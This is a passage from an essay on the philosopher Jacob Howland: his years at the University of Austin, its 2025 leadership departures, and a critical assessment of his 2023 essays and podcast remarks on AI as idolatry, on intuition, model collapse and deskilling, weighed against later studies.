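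He discussed Plato's cave again in a 2025 interview, Audible's *The Wisdom of Athens and Jerusalem and Lessons for Today*. When people meet only online, he said, algorithms feed their own preferences back to them and "isolate us in these multiple sub caves". Plato's prisoners, by contrast, all watched the same shadows. The seminars, with their shared books and no screens, look like a remedy for this isolation, though Howland may not have designed them with algorithms in mind.

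When the first students arrived, Howland said in a University of Austin press release that the university wanted them to "exercise sound judgment", a traditional aim of liberal education. His university profile described a higher goal, to form graduates who are "exemplary selves in the Socratic sense". That goal is bold, given that he had argued in *Glaucon's Fate* that Socrates himself failed with one of his most gifted companions.

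### UATX and the lessons of Tulsa

Parts of the speech read like a reply to True Commitment, but Howland did not mention Tulsa in it, so any connection between his fight there and his plans for UATX is an inference. He told the professors they were "sovereign" in the core work of education, whereas a committee under non-disclosure agreements had produced the cuts at Tulsa. He also said UATX stood on the firm ground of a Constitution and a Bill of Rights, which he called exceedingly rare in academia.

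In "The Uses and Abuses of Technology", a required course, students discuss what technology is, how it has shaped human life, and its benefits and dangers. The 2020 Quillette essay, probably by Howland, had criticized Tulsa for closing the majors in which students would ask such questions.

In other ways UATX resembles the plan he had opposed at Tulsa. It has interdisciplinary centres instead of departments, and its students work toward a bachelor's degree in liberal studies, so they cannot major in philosophy either. Howland praised the new faculty for not confining themselves to a single discipline. The important difference is that UATX requires every student to read Plato, while Tulsa's plan left philosophy as part of an optional minor.

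He had also become more willing to defend liberal education as useful. In 2019 he had accused Tulsa of turning into a trade school, but in 2024 he told the UATX faculty that chief executives were desperate for graduates who could work in teams, analyse information and express themselves clearly. He said the liberal education that parents remembered from college had given them "marketable knowledge and skills" as well as the pleasure of learning for its own sake.

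### The argument over UATX

Howland argued that the university was needed because others had failed. He said that since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, donors, parents, professors and politicians had expressed alarm at the illiberalism of American universities. He also said that serious academics wanted to work where their research and teaching did not have to conform to an ideology, and that people in North America, Europe and the English-speaking countries of the Pacific looked to UATX as "a beacon in darkness". He was speaking to raise morale, and offered no evidence for that last claim.

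Ellie Avishai, who wrote the 2025 Quillette article, gives a more concrete reason for wanting such a place. In 2017, when she was a doctoral student in education at Harvard, the student council asked everyone to pledge support for a set of political ideals. Avishai shared many of them but objected that the pledge made agreement a condition of belonging. When UATX was announced, she "went all in". In 2022 she and the sociologist Ilana Redstone brought their own project to UATX. It was later called the Mill Institute, and it helped schoolteachers run classrooms open to disagreement.

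Other academics distrusted UATX from the start. Michael Roth, the president of Wesleyan University, wrote in 2021 that it was misleadingly disparaging higher education to win over donors who disliked "woke warriors". Two prominent advisers, Robert Zimmer and the psychologist Steven Pinker, left within weeks of its announcement. Zimmer said that UATX's statements about higher education differed greatly from his own views, and Pinker later said that it had confused free speech with the political right. UATX apologized to both for not clarifying their roles sooner.

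The biologist Heather Heying resigned from the advisory board in December 2022, while Howland was in charge of the academic program, because she thought UATX was not committed enough to scientific inquiry. The core curriculum partly addresses her criticism by requiring every student to take two courses in science and two in quantitative reasoning, but together they account for only 12 of the 54 credits.

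Money is a harder problem, especially for Howland, who had accused Kaiser, a billionaire, of taking over his last university. UATX raised about $200 million before it opened, from donors who included the investors Bill Ackman and Jeff Yass and the property developer Harlan Crow. Lonsdale chairs the board. In November 2025, after Howland had left, UATX announced a further $100 million from Yass and said that it would never charge tuition or take government money. This is generous to students but leaves the university dependent on its donors. UATX's arrangement is more honest than the one Howland had accused Kaiser of, because its donors paid openly for a new institution rather than quietly redirecting an old one, but it does not protect a professor who disagrees with them.

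UATX is also still unaccredited, which can make it harder for graduates to get their degrees recognized elsewhere. The Middle States Commission on Higher Education made it a candidate for accreditation on 28 August 2025. UATX expects the final evaluation in March 2028 and hopes to be accredited before it awards its first degrees. New universities normally have to wait for accreditation, so the lack of it is only weak evidence about the quality of the teaching.

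There is little outside evidence about how well the curriculum works, since nobody has yet completed the four years. In autumn 2025 the first two classes had 150 students in total. If the first class did start with about 100, either the second was much smaller or many students had left.

### The changes of 2025

Kanelos gave up the presidency in January 2025 and became chancellor. A group of board members led by Lonsdale had reportedly persuaded the rest that he should go, and that the curriculum should emphasize technology more and great books less. In April, Lonsdale reportedly told faculty and staff that they had to oppose communism and socialism. The writer Michael Lind, who taught at UATX, asked what this meant and reportedly learned that the board would decide case by case whether "New Deal liberals" could work there. If these reports are accurate, the board was claiming authority over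 the curriculum and the faculty's opinions less than eight months after Howland called the professors sovereign. In his speech, he had not explained how the Constitution and Bill of Rights would bind the board.

Avishai lost her post too. UATX told her to leave after she publicly argued that one could criticize diversity programs without dismantling them completely, according to The New York Sun's *Top Leadership Exodus Bedevils University of Austin, the 'Anti-Woke' College*. She said she had "triggered" a powerful person at the university, which dismissed her and her whole team that evening. The article includes no reply from UATX. Her case is awkward for the university because she had believed in its founding promise and had rejected Roth's criticism at the time.

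Carlos Carvalho became president in May. In July the economist Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, left the advisory board, saying he was "not comfortable with the course that UATX has set". The advisers Nadine Strossen, Jonathan Rauch and Jonathan Haidt also resigned. They had objected to Carvalho's support for a proposal to make universities' federal funding depend on new rules. Kanelos left altogether on 1 October.

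Howland left the same year. The Sun, drawing on an analysis by the Chronicle of Higher Education, reported that 20 of UATX's 54 non-faculty staff had left since the start of 2025, including the provost. It gave no reason for the provost's departure, and neither Howland nor UATX seems to have explained it publicly. The reported turn away from great books would have most affected the program he had built, but only the timing suggests that he left because of it. Mike Shires, a former chief of staff who also left, attributed the departures partly to strategic decisions by the board and managers and partly to normal start-up turnover.

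### After UATX

Howland now has a post at a public university, the University of Texas at Austin. He is a Distinguished Visiting Professor in its School of Civic Leadership, although another version of his university profile lists him as a visiting professor. The local podcast City Cast Austin describes the School of Civic Leadership as a $100 million project backed by conservative politicians, including the state's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick.

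On 1 May 2026, The Free Press, which grew out of Bari Weiss's newsletter, published Howland's essay *Plato's Cave and the Rise of the Highly Educated Radical*. He opens by accusing professors of teaching generations of students to reduce individuals to "the flat abstractions of identity groups" and to see politics as a zero-sum contest. In his articles about Tulsa, he had mostly blamed administrators and a rich donor, and counted a Marxist economist among his closest allies.

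## The 2023 essays and conversation on artificial intelligence

Howland published two essays on AI in the British online magazine UnHerd in 2023, while he was running the academic program at UATX. He does not say in either why he took up the subject, so any account of how he came to it must be inferred from the dates and themes of his earlier work.

His 2020 Hillsdale lecture had already linked digital technology with surveillance. During the pandemic he wrote mostly about government by experts. In *How Covid despots humiliated America* (November 2021), he compared the Biden administration with the administrators who had restructured Tulsa, and accused both of using declared emergencies to wear down their opponents. He also wrote of the state's "fundamentally idolatrous desire to coin young souls exclusively in its own image", and he used the images of idols and coins again in his first essay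 on AI.

Two months later, in *Scientific tyranny has captured America*, he defined technocracy as a regime in which claims of expertise override political authority and replace debate. He thought elected officials had deferred to unelected health experts while technology companies restricted dissent. In July 2022, in *Ideology has poisoned the West*, he presented as a model the ancient republics, where citizens settled common concerns by arguing in public.

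OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Howland's first essay on AI followed a month later and treated AI as another authority to which people might surrender their judgement. The essay continued themes from his earlier work, but his choice of subject may also have a simpler explanation, since educators were widely discussing ChatGPT that spring and Howland was designing a curriculum.

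### The Golden Calf

In *AI is a false prophet*, published on 15 April, Howland (2023) thinks the most basic problem with AI may be idolatry, people's submission to something they made themselves and then credited with independent authority. The word comes from the Greek *eidōlon*, an insubstantial form such as a ghost, and *latreia*, service or worship.

Howland's main example is the Golden Calf. In Exodus, God has just freed the Israelites from Egypt, and Moses is on Mount Sinai. The people get tired of waiting for him and make his brother Aaron build them a god. Aaron melts down their gold earrings and casts a calf, and they announce that it brought them out of Egypt. Howland points out that they are twisting God's words, since the Ten Commandments open with God saying that he brought them out. By crediting an object they made, they in effect claim that they freed themselves and owe nothing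 to God or Moses. Howland concludes that the crowd is worshipping its own power.

Howland uses a joke from Aristophanes' *Clouds* to explain how a manufactured god gets its authority. A debtor offers to swear by the gods, and Socrates tells him that gods are not current coin at his school. The Greek word for coinage, *nomisma*, is related to *nomos*, law or custom. Howland infers that such a god, like money, has power only as long as people accept it.

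The golden calf's silence suited the Israelites because it meant the calf could not forbid them anything. Unlike the calf, AI can talk, but Howland considers its voice a human one, "fabricated from a digital sea of babble".

The comparison has a weak point, because a golden calf does nothing and has power only in the minds of its worshippers. Howland grants that AI can find patterns in data that people would miss, and that this is useful in medicine and transport. A doctor who relies on AI to find such patterns is not deceiving herself as the Israelites were. The charge of idolatry fits only when people obey AI on matters it has shown no ability to judge.

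Howland also recalls that Moses had the Levites slaughter the wrongdoers, and asks whether people who treat AI as the word of God should expect a similarly bloody end. But the killing in Exodus is a punishment that Moses orders, and Howland does not explain how deference to AI would lead to violence.

Howland was writing a few weeks after more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers called for a six-month pause in AI development. He mentions their letter and the demand for a complete global moratorium from someone he calls a founder of the field, who feared that everyone on Earth would die. He responds only with a question that he admits sounds like a joke: "What would Xi do?" He evidently doubts that China's leader would stop, but he does not argue the point, and he proposes no policy of his own in either essay.

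### Symbols and intuition

Howland bases his distrust of AI on a theory that intelligence has two parts. The first is discursive thinking, which analyzes and combines information through words, numbers and other symbols. The second is intuition, a direct grasp of reality against which people can check their symbols. He argues that AI has only the first, so it can rearrange descriptions of the world but cannot compare them with the world.

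He developed this idea on The Symbolic World in a conversation with Jonathan Pageau, a podcaster who interprets technology through Christian symbolism. They probably recorded it in late summer or early autumn 2023, since Howland mentions what he read on holiday that summer and Mosaic's *Artificial Intelligence and Idolatry in the Garden of Eden* (2023) recommended the video in October.

Howland began with Plato's distinction between arts of acquisition and arts of production. Philosophy is an art of acquisition because it takes in a reality it did not make, while technology is an art of production. The danger is that technology's products come between people and the world and eventually replace it. AI involves several such layers. People observe something, put it into words or mathematics, and encode it as data, and a screen then presents the result to somebody else.

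Howland said that a child learns what a cat is by meeting one and hearing the word a couple of times, and that AI cannot do this because it lacks intuition. He then raised the objection that the optic nerves and the brain also stand between a person and a cat. He accepted this but replied that directness is relative, and that intuition is the most direct access there is.

The concession weakens his argument more than he allowed. In April he had written that AI "has no direct and concrete ties to the actual world". If directness comes in degrees, a system that receives pictures from a camera has some tie to the world, and a more direct one than a system trained only on text. Howland would then need to say how much directness is enough, and why. The cat example does not help him, because it shows that children need fewer examples than machines do, not that they have a different kind of access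 to the world.

He is more convincing about knowing people. German uses *kennen* for knowing a person and *wissen* for knowing a fact. Howland told Pageau that a scientific account of him would not be the best kind of knowledge of him. In the essay, he says intuition tells people whether those closest to them deserve their trust. Such knowledge comes from a shared life in which each person can let the other down, and a chatbot has no such life with its user. But Howland admits that intuition is fallible. Someone who has trusted the wrong person often finds out by reviewing the evidence, which is discursive thinking.

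### Regurgitation and new results

In *AI is a false prophet*, Howland describes what AI produces as "artificial regurgitations" of shallow digital content. This no longer holds as a general claim, because in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a disproof that nobody had found before. It disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026).

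The result fits Howland's theory better than it fits his conclusion. Mathematics is done in symbols, and a system that analyses and combines symbols well enough can discover something new without intuition in his sense. He was wrong to assume that discursive thinking alone could only recycle existing ideas.

Pageau also predicted that ChatGPT would become "cannibalistic" and decline as it trained on its own output. Howland agreed and said he took some solace from the prediction. He described AI as scooping up mediocre text from the internet, adding more of the same, and repeating the process. To avoid decline, it would have to keep training on writing by people who think for themselves. A professor had told him about a student's paper on *Romeo and Juliet* in which Juliet catches a cab.

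Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each generation of a small language model on text generated by the previous one, and the output got steadily worse. But the decline was slight when they kept a tenth of the original human-written data. Developers can choose what they train on, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than those Howland and Pageau discussed.

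### The Justice App

Howland argues that when someone asks AI an ethical or political question, it either declines to answer or returns the likeliest answer from a mass of opinions, so its answer can be just or wise only by "happenstance". He blames this partly on bias, citing the left-wing slant he saw when ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard evaluated Biden and Trump. More fundamentally, he argues that machine learning cannot sort information by measures as ill-defined as justice and wisdom. Whether a decision is just cannot be checked the way a mathematician checks a proof.

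"Happenstance" is too strong. Pageau pointed out in their conversation that developers pay people to rate a model's answers as good or bad, then train it on the ratings. The answers therefore follow the raters' judgement, though that judgement may be poor.

Howland imagines a "Justice App" that instantly settles questions of distribution and punishment, and a public that treats it as an oracle. Even if its rulings were always fair, he would have grounds to object, because he had written in January 2022 that politics exercises practical reason and is "a school of virtue". Citizens who let an app rule for them would lose that schooling. No improvement in AI can answer this objection, since it is about what people ought to do for themselves. But people already let judges and arbitrators decide for them, and Howland does not say which decisions they may hand over.

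Howland extends the argument to religion. AI was already taking the place of clergy in some rituals, and Catholics could use a confession chatbot. He asks how a congregation could trust an AI religious leader that cannot trust the congregation in return.

### Abilities that fade

Howland also argues that human abilities fade when people stop using them, and that AI is "inexorably" changing how people think. He gives the example of students who use ChatGPT to do their homework for professors who may use it to write their lectures. He told Pageau that every technological advance takes something away from people's own capabilities.

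Pageau brought up an ancient version of this worry from Plato's *Phaedrus*. Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian god who invents writing and promises that it will improve memory. The king answers that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves. Howland thinks the story is about more than forgetting facts. He described AI as writing "on steroids", and he fears that people will lose a "living openness" to the fundamental things their souls need to take in.

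He was also thankful that Plato had written the dialogue down. Elay Shech, a philosopher at Auburn University, builds on that irony in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation. He argues that Plato knew how strong the criticism was and wrote dialogues to overcome it, because they provoke readers to object and think. In his own books, Howland says much the same about the dialogues, so he can hardly claim that everything that comes between a mind and reality dulls the mind.

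Shech adds that a language model, unlike a book, can answer questions, and suggests that students use one to test their views. This is a good reply to Pageau, who complained that a text cannot explain itself, but a weaker one to Howland, who worried about what people would stop doing for themselves.

Two studies from 2025 support part of his claim. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. Howland would expect this drop, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centres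 may account for some of it.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice than students without AI, but 17 percent lower on an exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers. They scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same on the exam as students without AI. Howland was right that AI can leave people less able, but the harm depended on how the tool worked, so it was not inevitable.

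Howland was a guest on EconTalk in June 2023. According to the episode, *Jacob Howland on the Hidden Human Costs of AI* (2023), his biggest concern was that people who outsource their thinking to machines will end up surrendering their liberty. The economist Tyler Cowen is much more optimistic. On the same podcast in 2026, he argued that college classes should devote significant time to teaching students how to use AI.

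Howland also worries about free time. The World Economic Forum had imagined AI freeing people for creative and spiritual pursuits, but Howland thought they were more likely to turn to drugs and sex robots. He cites John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that machines would largely free people from work within a century, and dreaded it because so few had learned how to use leisure. In his conversation with Pageau, Howland compared people whom AI puts out of work to lottery winners, who, he said, quit their jobs, move away and lose the structure of their lives. He had heard this from one of his son's teachers, who was making a documentary.

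Better evidence suggests the opposite. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and found that large wins had made people lastingly more satisfied with their lives. People who lose a job to a machine don't receive a prize, so Howland's remark that a pay cheque brings dignity applies better to them than his comparison with the lottery does.

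### Prometheus, Pandora, Eden and Babel

Howland (2023) returned to the subject on 17 July with *AI has always plagued mankind*. The "AI" of the title is mostly the human talent for getting what one wants through tools and tricks, which is much older than computers. He calls this talent "a kind of primitive artificial intelligence".

In Hesiod's story, gods and men once feasted together. Prometheus, a Titan whose name means forethought, divides an ox to cheat Zeus. He stuffs the meat into the unappetizing stomach and hides the bones under crisp fat. Zeus sees through the trick but takes the bones, and later hides fire from men. Prometheus steals it back. Zeus then has Hephaestus, the craftsman god, make Pandora, the first woman, who brings toil, illness and death. Howland dwells on the gold crown Hephaestus makes for her, which is covered with animals that look alive, just as he dwells on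 details in Plato. He thinks the crown shows that men lusted after godlike technical power as well as after Pandora.

He finds the same pattern in stories from Genesis, in which people's skill exceeds the political wisdom they need to live with it. Adam and Eve eat the fruit hoping to become like gods, then hide behind fig leaves. Cain murders his brother and founds the first city. His descendants are skilled in metalwork and music, but one, Lamech, is a violent boaster. After the Flood, the builders of Babel confuse order with "hive-like uniformity", and their city falls apart.

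The myths illustrate this view vividly, but they cannot show that it is true of AI. And if fire, clothing and city walls are all examples of the problem, the myths give no reason to fear a language model more than a power station, which Howland also mentions. He refers to AI in the modern sense only in passing, as a weapon of "information warfare" and as the engine of a coming technocracy.

The essay also opens with political claims that many readers would reject. Howland asks why the West is "sliding toward electronically enhanced totalitarianism", assuming that it is. He says that officials and technicians promoted a false conspiracy theory to cripple a sitting president, apparently meaning the allegation that Donald Trump's campaign had colluded with Russia. The special counsel, Robert Mueller, did not establish a conspiracy, but he documented Russian interference in the 2016 election.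 Howland also suggests that Covid may have been a Chinese bioweapon, released on purpose. American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but all of them judged that it was not developed as a weapon. Howland offers no evidence for these claims, and his reading of the myths does not depend on them.

He was just as gloomy with Pageau, who argued that AI was bound to become an instrument of tyranny. Either governments would use it to control people, or everyone, including terrorists, would have it and governments would impose control in response. Howland said he hated to admit it but thought Pageau was "absolutely right". Neither of them considered whether laws could limit what governments do with AI. Howland was more hopeful in the July essay, which he ended by saying that human character need not be destiny.

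Howland told Pageau that he was not against technology and that it was here to stay. He gave Hephaestus as a good example, since robot maidens help him in the *Iliad* and he is still, in Howland's view, the most humane of the gods. Howland took his remedy from the American historian Henry Adams, who contrasted the Virgin, his symbol for religion's power in the Middle Ages, with the dynamo, his symbol for modern technology. Howland said that people could control the dynamo only if something higher guided them, though it did not have to be Christianity. His practical advice was that schools should be in person, with a living teacher in a classroom.

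### Since 2023

Howland seems to have made no sustained argument about AI since then. UnHerd lists twenty of his pieces from November 2021 to January 2025, and only the two from 2023 have AI in their titles. In *We are all prisoners in Plato's Cave*, Howland (2024) makes the complaint about algorithms and separate caves that he repeated in his 2025 interview. In *The extinction of the political animal*, Howland (2024) returns to the theme of disuse, writing that people's "political muscles have atrophied". He does not mention AI in either piece. In the second, he gives technology a smaller role than he did in 2023, saying that it "merely amplifies" the pressure to conform, which he considers a disease of all democracies.

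The closest Howland has come to discussing AI recently is a clause in *Liberal Education as Civic Renewal* (Howland, 2026), an essay on the educator Eva Brann. He writes that citizens cannot offload the work of determining truth to specialists, "much less to machines", and that they must keep the right to judge the character and competence of experts. He does not discuss how they should judge a machine.
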